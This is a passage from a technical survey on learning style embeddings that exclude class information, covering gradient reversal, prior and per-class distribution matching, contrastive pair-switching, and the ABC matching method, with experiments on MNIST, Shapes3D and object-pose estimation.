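Another approach is to train a predictor D to identify the class from the style code, while training the encoder to make the predictor fail. If λ sets the strength of this contest, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{Enc},\,\text{Dec}}\;\max_{D}\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(y\mid z)\big]$$

where the first term is the reconstruction loss. The predictor tries to raise the probability of the correct class and the encoder tries to lower it.

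*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to train both at once. A gradient reversal layer, R, sits between the encoder and the predictor. It passes the style code forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back:

$$R(z)=z,\qquad \frac{dR}{dz}=-\lambda I$$

No function satisfies both equations, so *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) treats R as a "pseudo-function". Both papers used the layer to make features similar across image collections. To remove class information from a style code, the same method is used with the class label in place of the collection label.

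Suppose the input is a 3 and the predictor gives that label a probability of 0.8. The predictor's weights change to raise that probability, while the reversed gradient changes the encoder's weights to lower it. After many steps, the predictor should do no better than chance.

The gradient reversal layer must go between the encoder and the predictor. If the predictor's own weights also received reversed gradients, both networks would be trained to make the predictions wrong. The encoder could then record the class clearly while the predictor's last layers turned every right answer into a wrong one. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018) describes this as a way to "throw the game".

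Even with the layer in the right place, a failing predictor is weak evidence that the class is gone. The leakage is

$$I(z;y)=H(y)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log D(y\mid z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid z)\,\|\,D(y\mid z)\big)$$

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the code, and the KL term measures how far the predictor falls short of the best possible one. With a perfect predictor, the KL term is zero and the encoder can win only by removing information. With an imperfect one, the encoder can also win by making the KL term large, which means storing the class in a form that this predictor hasn't learned to read. That is why *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) could report substantial leakage past an adversary that was at chance.

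*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that leftover information is more likely when the predictor has limited capacity or when the unwanted attribute correlates with the target. More capacity can help with the first problem but not the second. If 7s lean more than 3s, forcing I(z;y) to zero with any loss would damage the measurement of slant, so the conditional requirement of Almudévar and Ortega would be a fairer target.

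Yasutomi and Tanaka use a similar adversarial method without class labels. They first train a content code on altered copies of images and freeze it. An extra network then estimates a lower bound on the mutual information between the content and style codes, while the style encoder is trained to reduce that estimate. This method has the same weakness, because reducing a lower bound on the mutual information doesn't necessarily reduce the mutual information itself.

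### Matching the style codes to a fixed distribution

Prior matching avoids class predictors altogether. It trains the encoder so that the style codes of all images, taken together, follow a fixed distribution called the prior, usually the standard normal N(0, I). In *Adversarial Autoencoders*, a discriminator compares the codes with random draws from the prior. Later methods often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs no second network:

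$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,w)$$

Here z and z′ are style codes, w and w′ are draws from the prior, and k is a similarity that decreases with distance, such as exp(−‖z−w‖²/2σ²). The MMD is zero when the codes and the draws have the same distribution, because codes are then as similar to draws as to each other.

Bach and colleagues prove in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* that a style code with zero MMD can still carry class information. For example, an encoder whose style code is a single number could divide the normal distribution into ten slices of equal probability, putting every 0 below −1.28, every 1 between −1.28 and −0.84, and so on, up to every 9 above 1.28. If the digits are equally common and each fills its slice in the right proportions, the codes together match the normal distribution exactly, so the MMD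 is zero. Yet the slice always reveals the digit, and the position within the slice can still record slant.

The general proof is short. Let φ be the density of the prior, and let A₁ to A_K be regions that divide the space into K parts of probability 1/K. Give class k the part of the prior that lies in A_k, so that q(z|y=k) equals Kφ(z) inside the region and zero outside it. Averaging over equally common classes gives

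$$q(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}K\,\varphi(z)\,\mathbf{1}[z\in A_k]=\varphi(z)$$

because each point z belongs to exactly one region. The overall distribution therefore matches the prior exactly, and any measure of distance between the two is zero. But the region determines the class, so no uncertainty remains once z is known, and

$$I(z;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid z)=\log K-0=\log K,$$

the maximum possible. Bach and colleagues present this as a deliberate worst case and do not expect training to produce such slices. The proof establishes that no score computed from the overall distribution of style codes can rule out leakage, however small the score is.

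The KL penalty of a variational autoencoder is somewhat stronger than prior matching. Averaged over images, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The mutual information I(x;z) limits leakage, since the code can't hold more information about the digit than about the whole image. But to guarantee that the code doesn't fully identify the digit, the penalty would have to reduce I(x;z) below 3.3 bits, which leaves little capacity for style.

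With class labels, there is a direct repair. The encoder can match the style codes of each class to the prior separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{per-class}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(\{z_i:y_i=k\},\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The sliced code now has a high loss because the codes for the 0s alone don't form a full bell curve. If every class matched the prior exactly, the mutual information between code and label, I(z;y), would be zero. The idea goes back to *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015), which uses a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty to bring together the codes of two groups, such as people with and without a sensitive attribute. The penalty was added because the code could otherwise contain information about the group when the group was correlated with the label.

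### Four sources of mismatch

Prior matching has another purpose, which is to generate new images. To draw a new 3, a user takes a content code c from a distribution p(c|y) set aside for 3s, takes a style code from the prior p(z), and decodes the pair. This works reliably only if such pairs resemble those that the encoder produces from real 3s. Bach and colleagues measure the mismatch as

$$M=\mathbb{E}_y\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c,z\mid y)\,\|\,p(c\mid y)\,p(z)\big)$$

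The logarithm inside this divergence can be written as a sum:

$$\log\frac{q(c,z\mid y)}{p(c\mid y)\,p(z)}=\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}+\log\frac{q(z\mid y)}{q(z)}+\log\frac{q(c\mid y)}{p(c\mid y)}+\log\frac{q(c,z\mid y)}{q(c\mid y)\,q(z\mid y)}$$

The added factors cancel, and averaging over the encoder's pairs gives

$$M=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)+I(z;y)+\mathbb{E}_y\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\mid y)\,\|\,p(c\mid y)\big)+I(c;z\mid y)$$

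Each term describes a separate fault:

- KL(q(z)‖p(z)) is the distance between the style codes as a whole and the prior.
- I(z;y) is the leakage of class into the style code.
- The average of KL(q(c|y)‖p(c|y)) is the distance between the content codes of each class and the distribution set aside for them.
- I(c;z|y) is the dependence between the two codes within a class. It is positive if, for example, slanted 3s and upright 3s have different content codes.

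No term can be negative, so a close match to the prior can't make up for leakage. Ordinary prior matching targets only KL(q(z)‖p(z)). For a style embedding, the main term to check is I(z;y), the mutual information between the style code and the class label. A positive value of I(c;z|y), the mutual information between the content and style codes given the label, can indicate that the content code contains style.

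### Probing the style codes on MNIST

Bach and colleagues measured how far real models fall short of a style code that ignores the class label. Their main model, F-CS-WAE, has a 64-number content code, which training organises by digit label, and a 128-number style code, which training matches to the normal distribution. They encoded 2,048 test images, trained a linear probe on 80% of them to predict the digit from the style code, and tested it on the rest. They also probed four ordinary autoencoders.

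| Model | Distance from prior (MMD) | Digit from code |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.0002 | 87.4% |
| WAE-MMD | 0.0576 | 93.0% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.0002 | 73.9% |
| FactorVAE | 0.0009 | 75.9% |
| F-CS-WAE | 0.0013 | 100.0% |
| F-CS-WAE with per-class matching | 0.0015 | 42.6% |
| Chance | | 10% |

The F-CS-WAE style code is close to the prior as measured by MMD, yet a probe can recover the digit from it every time. Per-class matching leaves the MMD almost unchanged but cuts the probe's accuracy by more than half.

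The four ordinary autoencoders provide weaker evidence because they aren't designed to produce a class-free code. Each has a single code that must hold the whole image, including the digit. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE discourage dependence between the coordinates of the code, but not between the code and the label. The four models' scores illustrate the proposition by showing that a code can be near its prior and still full of class information, but they don't show that a method designed to remove the class has failed.

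Bach and colleagues then compared several remedies on the same model. In the table, HSIC is a penalty on statistical dependence between the style code and the label. The last column estimates I(c;z|y) from the decomposition, which is the dependence between the content and style codes within a class.

| Remedy | Digit from style code | Dependence within class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0037 |
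| Matching in the manner of *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* | 46% | 0.0042 |
| Per-class matching | 42.6% | 0.0043 |
| HSIC penalty | 37% | 0.0041 |
| Gradient reversal | 21% | 0.0044 |
| Added penalty on dependence within class | 40% | 0.0016 |

Gradient reversal removed the most class information, though a classifier could still predict the class from the style code with 21% accuracy, about twice the chance level. Only the penalty on within-class dependence reduced that dependence much, which fits the decomposition.

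Each probe score in these two tables comes from one run with one random seed. The fall from 100% to 21% is large, but the order of the remedies at 37%, 42.6% and 46% could easily change with another seed. The last column has more support because a repeat of four rows with five seeds gave 0.0017 for the added penalty and about 0.004 for each of no remedy, per-class matching and gradient reversal.

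The probe's 42.6% accuracy shows that the per-class matching was incomplete, since exact matching would have reduced the accuracy to chance. A likely reason is that a training batch of 128 images has only about 13 of each digit, too few to estimate the shape of a distribution in 128 dimensions well. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 1 lowered the probe's accuracy from 84.5% to 42.6%, but raising it again to 3 left the accuracy at 43.0%.

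The same experiment shows that the distance between class averages is a poor measure of leakage. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the average style codes of the ten digits were a third as far apart as without the penalty, yet the probe still identified the digit 99.3% of the time. A probe can separate classes that are close together if the codes within each class vary even less in the direction of the gap.

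Shrinking the style code lowered the probe's accuracy on MNIST only to 92.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the same change lowered it from 86.9% to 44.0%. Four other changes to the model and its training, such as dropping an initial phase of training on reconstruction alone, left the accuracy on MNIST above 97%.

Methods designed to separate the codes also leaked in this set-up. Bach and colleagues trained two methods from each of three families on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy was 20% to 45% for gradient reversal and a related adversarial method, 25% to 50% for methods that match distributions by group, and 15% to 40% for LORD and leakage filtering, all above chance. These ranges aren't enough to rank the families, because they combine methods and datasets, with one seed for each.

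Choosing a style code to suit the intended class improves generation but leaves class information in the style codes. When Bach and colleagues drew style codes for F-CS-WAE from the prior, an independent classifier assigned only 16% of the generated MNIST digits to the intended class. Per-class matching raised this to 66%. Drawing the style code from a normal distribution fitted to the intended class raised it to 97% without retraining. On CIFAR-10, this last method reached only 41%, while reusing style codes from real images of the class reached 88%. This may be enough for someone who wants to generate images, but it doesn't help someone who wants an embedding of slant, because the style codes of 3s and 7s are as different as before.

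### Reversing the roles of the pairs

Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), in *CLEAR*, return to contrastive training and add comparisons between classes. For each image i, their loss adds up the similarity of its style code to those of its own class, P, and to those of the other classes, Q:

$$P_i=\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{s(z_i,z_j)/\tau},\qquad Q_i=\sum_{j:\;y_j\neq y_i}e^{s(z_i,z_j)/\tau}$$

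A contrastive loss for learning the class would be −log(P/(P+Q)), which falls as images of the same class come together. CLEAR applies that loss to the content code and applies the pair-switching loss to the style code:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{Q_i}{P_i+Q_i}$$

If the style codes of 3s cluster together, P is large and so is the loss. Training lowers the loss by moving these codes away from each other and towards those of other digits. The pair-switching loss can't fall below zero. Flipping the sign of the ordinary loss would push the codes in the same direction, but the flipped loss would have no lower limit and could overwhelm the other terms.

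The loss doesn't reward keeping any style. If every image had the same style code, P and Q would depend only on the number of images in each group, and with ten equally common digits the loss would be about −log 0.9, or 0.105. A style code that recorded slant perfectly and ignored the digit would have to spread images out without improving the loss much. Sun and colleagues therefore train the style code inside a variational autoencoder, whose decoder needs the style.

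Sun and colleagues also prove that the loss is greater than I(z;y) − log N, where N is the number of images in the batch, so they expect that minimising the loss will reduce leakage. The bound offers little assurance in practice. With K classes, I(z;y) is at most log K, so I(z;y) − log N is negative whenever the batch has more images than classes. The loss is never negative, so the inequality then holds even if the style code reveals the class completely. A simulation gives better support. When they widened three clusters of random points until the clusters overlapped, the loss fell along with an estimate of the mutual information.

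To score separation, they compare how much the individual coordinates of the two codes reveal about the class:

$$\mathrm{gMIG}=\frac{\bar I_c-\bar I_z}{H(y)}$$

where Ī_c is the mutual information between a single coordinate of the content code and the class, averaged over the coordinates, and Ī_z is the same average for the style code. On MNIST digits with added visual changes, such as stripes, zigzags or altered brightness, the full method scored 0.305. Without the pair-switching loss it scored 0.265, and without either contrastive loss it scored 0. Most of the gain thus came from training the content code. The full method scored 0.46 on coloured digits, but only 0.11 on a harder set that mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

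The score can't show that the style code is free of class information, because it would also rise if the content code improved while the style code stayed the same. It also measures one coordinate at a time, so it can miss class information that is present only in a combination of coordinates. A probe on the whole style code would be a stricter test.

Sun and colleagues found that separation was worse when the weight on the KL penalty was above 1, and they used a weight of 1/8 for the digits with added visual changes. In this method, strengthening the KL penalty to remove class information from the style code may therefore worsen the separation.

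They also tested whether the content code helps a classifier recognise familiar classes in unfamiliar styles. In each of ten random splits, every class appeared in some styles during training and in others during testing. Models trained with the contrastive loss generally did better than ML-VAE. Pair switching performed about as well as three alternative penalties on mutual information and was simpler to train because it needed no extra network. These classifiers used only the content code, so their accuracy is evidence of how well that code handles new styles, but at most indirect evidence of whether the style code ignores the class.

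## Isolating style by matching items across classes

To isolate slant, contrastive training would need pairs such as a 3 and a 7 that lean the same way, but class labels don't identify these pairs. In *Learning ABCs*, Murphy and colleagues proposed Approximate Bijective Correspondence (ABC), which searches for the pairs during training. It doesn't need a decoder or style labels.

### Why altered copies preserve content

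In standard contrastive training, the partners are two altered copies of the same image. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues explains what an embedding g retains when it learns from such pairs. For an image x and its altered copy x̃, they study the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2-H(g(x))$$

where H is the entropy, which is highest when the embeddings fill the available space evenly. InfoNCE approximates this loss when the number of negatives is large. The partner's similarity supplies the first term and the negatives supply the second.

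Content in the theorem means whatever the alterations never change, and style is the rest. The proof has four steps:

1. Some function reaches the lowest possible loss. It depends only on content, so both copies get the same embedding, and it spreads the contents evenly.
2. Any other function with the lowest loss must therefore also give both copies the same embedding and fill the space evenly.
3. If such a function depended on style, two copies with different styles would get different embeddings. Every style factor changes in some of the pairs, so the loss would rise.
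4. A smooth function of content that fills the space evenly turns out to be invertible, so it keeps all the content.

The theorem assumes continuous factors that the image fully determines, unlimited data and a perfectly minimized loss. In simulations with five content and five style variables, the embedding explained at least 98% of the variation in content. It explained 7% of the variation in style when the two were independent and 80% when content influenced style. The 80% is consistent with the theorem because content that influences style can also predict much of it, as with the yellow bananas.

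The embedding also needs the right number of coordinates. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave it more coordinates than there were content variables, the extra ones stored style, because doing so raised the entropy.

The choice of alterations therefore decides what counts as content, sometimes in surprising ways. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained embeddings on computer-drawn scenes of objects from seven classes, so random guessing would give a class accuracy of about 0.14. The table shows the accuracy for class and the share of variation explained (R²) for three other factors.

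| Alterations | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

With crops alone, the embedding recorded the background hue and nothing about the class, although cropping is meant to preserve the class. Hue probably made it easy to match an image to its partner, so training did little to encode anything harder to learn. Adding colour distortion made hue useless for matching, and the embedding then recorded the class. But it still explained 93% of the variation in the spotlight's position, which is independent of the class in these scenes. This contradicts von Kügelgen and colleagues' conclusion that the two alterations together isolate the class as the only content.

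The theorem guarantees recovery of content only as a block, in which individual factors may be mixed. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) separates factors within the block by varying the strength of the alterations. On dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, the factors to separate were horizontal position, vertical position and size. Without varied strengths, the embedding's coordinates mixed these factors. A nearest-neighbour predictor recovered the factors about equally well with and without varied strengths (R² of 0.88 and 0.85), so the variation mainly changed which coordinates held the information. The benefit did not extend to the largest variation tested.

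To keep slant instead of the digit, the same training would need an alteration that turns a 3 into a 7 without changing its slant, which ordinary image operations can't do. For some kinds of style, however, a single image already contains suitable pairs. *IntraStyler* (2026) learns the appearance of MRI scans by pairing each block with a partner cut from a different place in the same scan. The negatives are copies of the partner with altered intensity. They show the same anatomy, so only appearance distinguishes the partner from them. This works because a scan has roughly the same appearance throughout. A single handwritten digit contains no second piece with different content and the same slant.

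*SplitJEPA* (2026) learns separate invariant and variant parts without reconstructing its input, but it also starts from known matches. The matched recordings show the same cube-pushing task but differ in execution and surroundings. Its theory includes a condition like the one in step 3: if the matched recordings never differ in some direction, agreement between them can't remove that direction from the invariant part.

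### Letting the network find the partners

ABC uses the grouping by class but no matches across groups. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a set of images from one class and a set from another, such as 64 threes and 64 sevens. A single network turns them into embeddings u₁ to uₙ and v₁ to vₘ.
2. For each uᵢ, compute a soft nearest neighbour ũᵢ in the other set. This is an average of all the v's, with most of the weight on the closest ones.
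3. Starting from ũᵢ, try to identify uᵢ among all the u's, using InfoNCE.
4. Repeat the procedure in the other direction, from the v's to the u's and back, and add the two losses.

With similarity s and temperature τ, the soft nearest neighbour is

$$\tilde u_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(u_i,v_k)/\tau}}$$

The probability pᵢ of returning from ũᵢ to uᵢ, and the loss in one direction, are

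$$p_i=\frac{e^{s(\tilde u_i,u_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(\tilde u_i,u_k)/\tau}},\qquad \mathcal{L}(U,V)=\frac1n\sum_i(-\ln p_i)$$

The full loss is L(U,V) + L(V,U). It uses a soft nearest neighbour, which changes smoothly as the embeddings move, because an ordinary nearest neighbour would jump from one item to another and give training no useful gradient.

The loss is low when each 3 has its own counterpart among the 7s and vice versa, which is the approximate one-to-one correspondence in the method's name. Encoding the digit doesn't help lower the loss because all 64 candidates share the same digit, as with same-class negatives. A property helps only if it varies within both sets, as slant and thickness do.

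The core of the loss comes from video alignment. In *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019) matched moments across videos of the same action, such as when a hand first touches the bottle in videos of pouring. They took a frame from one video, found its soft nearest neighbour in another, and trained the network to return to the original frame. With squared distance and a temperature of 1, the ABC loss in one direction is the same formula. They also tried a version that penalises returning to a nearby frame less than returning to a distant one, but it requires ordered items, and a set of digits has no order.

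### A worked example

Suppose the embedding is a single number and the similarity is minus the squared distance, with a temperature of 1. One set contains two 3s, which the network places at 0 and 2. The other contains two 7s, at 0.2 and 1.8.

The 3 at 0 has squared distances of 0.04 and 3.24 to the 7s. The weights are proportional to e^(−0.04) and e^(−3.24), or about 0.961 and 0.039 after scaling them to add up to 1. Its soft nearest neighbour is therefore

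$$\tilde u=0.961\times0.2+0.039\times1.8\approx0.263$$

The squared distance from this point is 0.069 to the original 3 and 3.018 to the other 3. The probability of returning to the right one is

$$\frac{e^{-0.069}}{e^{-0.069}+e^{-3.018}}\approx0.950$$

and the loss is −ln 0.950, or about 0.05. The 3 at 2 has the same loss by symmetry, and the calculation from the 7s to the 3s and back also gives 0.05 per item.

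Now suppose the embedding encodes only the class, with both 3s at 0 and both 7s at 2. The soft nearest neighbour of either 3 is then 2. From there, the two 3s are equally far away, so the probability of returning to the right one is one half, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per item. An embedding that gives every image the same number has the same loss. Training can get below 0.69 only by separating the items within each set.

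The loss depends only on where the points lie, not on which image lies at each point. In the example, if the 3 at 0 and the 7 at 0.2 both lean left, the embedding represents slant well. If the network mirrors the 7s, so that the 7 at 0.2 leans right, the loss is still 0.05. This is the reference ambiguity again, in which each class has its own convention for the style code. The network could even match slant in one class with thickness in another.

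Two things make such mismatches less likely, though neither rules them out. The same network embeds every class, so a separate rule for 7s is harder to learn than one rule for all classes. Training also pairs each class with many others, and the matches across all these pairs have to be consistent with one another. Good results on object pose suggest that gross mismatches were not typical in that case.

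### An offset that the loss ignores

An embedding with more than one coordinate can have a low ABC loss and still contain the class. The following derivation shows how. Let the style coordinates of the 3s be aᵢ and those of the 7s be bⱼ, and add one more coordinate at right angles to them. Set this coordinate to 0 for every 3 and to h for every 7:

$$u_i=(a_i,0),\qquad v_j=(b_j,h)$$

The squared distance between a 3 and a 7 is then ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² + h². The extra h² puts the same factor in the numerator and the denominator of the weights, where it cancels:

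$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{-\|a_i-b_j\|^2/\tau}\,e^{-h^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-\|a_i-b_k\|^2/\tau}\,e^{-h^2/\tau}}=\frac{e^{-\|a_i-b_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-\|a_i-b_k\|^2/\tau}}$$

The shift doesn't change the weights. Because they add up to 1, the soft nearest neighbour is (ãᵢ, h), where ãᵢ is the weighted average of the bⱼ. Its squared distance to each 3 is ‖aₖ − ãᵢ‖² + h². The h² term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the second fraction too. The same holds in the other direction, so the loss doesn't depend on h.

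In the worked example, the 3s would lie at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and the 7s at (0.2, h) and (1.8, h). The loss is 0.05 per item whether h is 0 or 1,000. But if h is anything other than 0, the second coordinate identifies the digit perfectly. With h = 10, the image nearest to the 3 at (0, 0) is the other 3, which has a different slant. A search limited to 7s would still find the right match.

The cancellation is a general property of InfoNCE. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, note that the loss doesn't change when a term that depends only on the starting item appears in every comparison. Here, that term is h².

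It is exact only for squared distance, which Murphy and colleagues used for Shapes3D and MNIST. With ordinary distance, an offset of 10 in the same example raises the loss from about 0.27 to 0.69 per item, because a long offset makes all the candidates almost equally far away. The network can still compensate by stretching the style coordinates. With cosine similarity, an offset uses up part of each embedding's fixed length, leaving less room for style.

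Training on images and captions produces offsets of this kind in practice. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) found that the difference between the embeddings of images and of their captions was close to a constant vector at right angles to the directions in which the embeddings vary. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains how this offset arises. Before training, images and captions form two tight clusters far apart. Training first removes the variation within each cluster along the line between the two clusters. It then aligns the pairs in all other directions, which brings the loss close to zero but leaves the gap in place. The proof covers the second stage and assumes that the matches between the two groups are balanced, which was approximately true late in training.

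The comparison with ABC is imperfect because images and captions come with known partners and differ from each other much more than 3s and 7s do. ABC also uses one network for both sets, so the classes may start closer together. But the ABC loss has no gradient along a pure offset, so minimizing it does not directly remove an offset that comes from the random starting weights.

Chowers and colleagues close the gap after training by moving one group towards the mean of the other. For many image–text models, this made the results more robust to small disturbances without reducing accuracy. The equivalent for a style embedding would be to subtract the class average from each image's embedding. That requires knowing the class of every image at test time. It would also erase a real difference in slant if 7s lean more than 3s on average.

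Another remedy is to require the style codes to have the same distribution in every class, as the per-class matching in the previous section does. The offset would violate this requirement. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, prove that a similar requirement can separate content from style with as few as two collections of unmatched data. They reverse the names, so their "content" is what all the collections share. Their theorem also requires content and style to be independent, both in the data and in the learned codes.

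The theorem also requires that any group of images not defined by slant alone make up a different share of at least two collections. Collections that contain one digit each don't meet this condition. Suppose half the 3s and half the 7s lean left. The group made up of left-leaning 3s and right-leaning 7s then accounts for half of each collection, even though slant alone doesn't define it. The condition matters because a code that mirrored slant for the 7s would match the distributions exactly and still pair images that lean opposite ways.

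### Altered copies and unsorted images

Murphy and colleagues extended the basic method in two ways. Double augmentation removes properties that vary within the sets but are unwanted, such as brightness or background. Each training step makes two altered copies of every image, with embeddings uᵢ⁽¹⁾ and uᵢ⁽²⁾. The network computes the soft nearest neighbour from the first copy but has to return to the second, so the probability in the loss becomes

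$$p_i=\frac{e^{s(\tilde u_i^{(1)},\,u_i^{(2)})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(\tilde u_i^{(1)},\,u_k^{(2)})/\tau}}$$

If the two copies differ in brightness, brightness can't guide the return. As in DCoDR, the alterations must leave the wanted factor unchanged, so the digits can't be tilted if slant is the wanted factor. The factors that remain are those that vary within both sets and survive the alterations.

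The other extension, ABC-X, replaces one of the two sets with a random sample of unsorted images. For example, one set might contain only 3s while the other contains digits of every class. The digit class can't help match images between the sets, because it is the same for every 3. Only one set in each pair needs labels, and the unsorted images can come from a different source, such as real photographs when the labeled images are computer-drawn.

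The unsorted set also changes the derivation above. Suppose the 3s lie at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the unsorted set contains a 3 at (0.2, 0) and a 7 at (1.8, 2). The offset of the 7 no longer appears in every comparison, so it doesn't cancel. The soft nearest neighbour of the 7 among the 3s is about (1.92, 0). Its squared distance is 4.01 to the 7 and 2.96 to the 3 at (0.2, 0), so the return is more likely to go to the wrong image. Averaged over both directions, the loss rises from about 0.05 to 0.72 per item. In this example, an offset increases the loss when one set mixes the classes, although Murphy and colleagues introduced ABC-X for a different purpose.

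### What the method isolated on Shapes3D

The derivation shows only what the loss permits, so experiments are needed to show what training does. On Shapes3D, Murphy and colleagues could hold any of the six factors constant within each set. They trained on pairs of 32-image sets for 2,000 steps, with an embedding of 64 numbers and no altered copies of the images. They then added noise to the embedding at the scale set by the temperature, estimated its mutual information with each factor, and averaged the results over ten runs.

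The embeddings contained almost no information about the inactive factors. Offsets much larger than the noise would have added such information, so training evidently did not produce them here. This result comes from experiments on one dataset with one network design, and the loss does not guarantee it for others.

The embedding recorded scale, shape and orientation only when none of the three hues varied within the sets. When at least one hue varied, the embedding recorded hue instead, even if the geometric factors varied too. Murphy and colleagues presume that hue is easier to learn and serves as a shortcut, much as background hue was recorded instead of object class in the experiments with crops.

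Part of the explanation is that matching 32 images doesn't require every factor. Each hue in Shapes3D has ten possible values, so two active hues give a hundred combinations, enough to tell most of the images in a set apart. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the network also didn't learn shape or orientation in the 2,000 steps when only one hue was active. In that case, about three images in each set share each hue value, so adding shape or orientation to the embedding would have improved the matches.

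Larger sets isolated more of the active factors and increased the information about each one, because finding the right item among more candidates requires finer distinctions. Set size gives some control over how much the embedding retains, but not over which factor it learns first. To isolate orientation and not hue, a user has to make hue useless for matching, either by holding it constant within the sets or by randomly changing it in the altered copies. Murphy and colleagues list the method's tendency to favor easy factors as a limitation and advise users to examine the learned embedding carefully.

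ABC-X did as well as ABC on these tests. Inactive factors stayed out of the embedding even when one of the two sets was a random sample of the whole dataset. This fits the argument that a factor must vary within both sets to be useful.

### Training time on handwritten digits

For MNIST, Murphy and colleagues grouped the images by digit into sets of 64. They used an eight-dimensional embedding with squared distance, a temperature of 1 and no altered copies of the images. They withheld all the 9s from training. The embedding arranged the 9s by stroke thickness and slant, so what the network had learned about style carried over to a new digit.

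Training took 500 steps and less than 30 seconds on an NVIDIA V100 processor. Each step used two sets of 64 images, for a total of 64,000 images, or roughly one pass through the training data.

They timed ABC against two other methods on an older processor, the NVIDIA K80. The first was CC-VAE, the cycle-consistent autoencoder of Jha and colleagues. The second, by Sanchez, Serrurier and Ortner, has no decoder but trains seven networks in two stages, first for content and then for style.

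| Method | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|
| ABC | 47.8 |
| Sanchez, Serrurier and Ortner | 70.2 |
| CC-VAE | 150.2 |

Each pass of ABC was about 1.5 times as fast as one of the method of Sanchez and colleagues and three times as fast as one of CC-VAE, but most of the claimed advantage comes from needing fewer passes. Murphy and colleagues report that the competing methods needed orders of magnitude more passes to isolate style, though they judged this from pictures of retrieved digits, not a numerical score. They did not time ML-VAE, and the same pictures complicate the comparison with it because its style code arranged digits by thickness and slant much as ABC did early in training. This order faded as training continued.

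ABC saves time because it doesn't have to describe the whole image. CC-VAE must learn to redraw every digit before its style code is useful, and the method of Sanchez and colleagues has no style code until its second stage. But ABC can't generate an image from one digit's content and another's style. It also has no decoder to make it retain every aspect of style, so it may drop any aspect that isn't needed to tell 64 digits apart.

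## Object pose: reading the angle from the nearest rendered image

MNIST has no labels for slant or thickness, so Murphy and colleagues had to judge their digit embeddings from pictures. Object pose has a true value in degrees, which makes a numerical score possible. They obtained one by codebook lookup:

1. Render 3D models from many known angles and embed each image. The embeddings and their angles form the codebook.
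2. Embed a test photograph with the same network.
3. Find the codebook image with the most similar embedding and take its angle as the estimate.
4. Measure the rotation that separates the estimate from the true pose.

Training needs no pose labels, and the rendering software supplies the angles for the codebook. If the matrices R_a and R_b describe the two poses, the rotation error is

$$d(R_a,R_b)=\arccos\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}(R_a^{\top}R_b)-1}{2}\right)$$

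where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For an object that turns only about a vertical axis, this is the difference between the two angles, taken the short way round. Angles of 350° and 10° therefore differ by 20°. The usual summaries are the median error and the share of photographs with an error below a threshold, such as 30°. Guessing the horizontal angle at random gives a median error of about 90°.

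Lookup can also detect the reference ambiguity, which the training losses could not. The cars in the codebook differ from the one in the photograph, so lookup would return wrong angles if the embedding gave each car model its own zero angle.

### From renders to photographs

Murphy and colleagues trained on rendered images of cars and chairs. Each set showed one 3D model from random viewpoints. For ABC-X, they gradually mixed unlabelled photographs into one of the two sets, up to an average of 10%. For double augmentation, they made altered copies of the images by shifting the crop, changing the colours and, for the renders, replacing the background. The network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier pretrained on photographs, with a few new layers that output 64 numbers.

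The test photographs came from Pascal3D+, a collection annotated with object poses. The results are averages over ten random codebooks, each holding 1,800 renders that the network had not seen in training. With 1,800 viewpoints scattered at random over a hemisphere, the nearest is less than 2° away on average, so gaps in the codebook explain little of the error.

| Method | Cars: median error | Cars: within 30° | Chairs: median error | Chairs: within 30° |
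|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-X | 13.0° | 73% | 16.8° | 74% |
| ABC, no photographs in training | 15.1° | 65% | 22.1° | 60% |
| ResNet, intermediate layer | 15.8° | 64% | 47.7° | 37% |
| Matching across sets alone | 23.1° | 59% | 58.3° | 40% |
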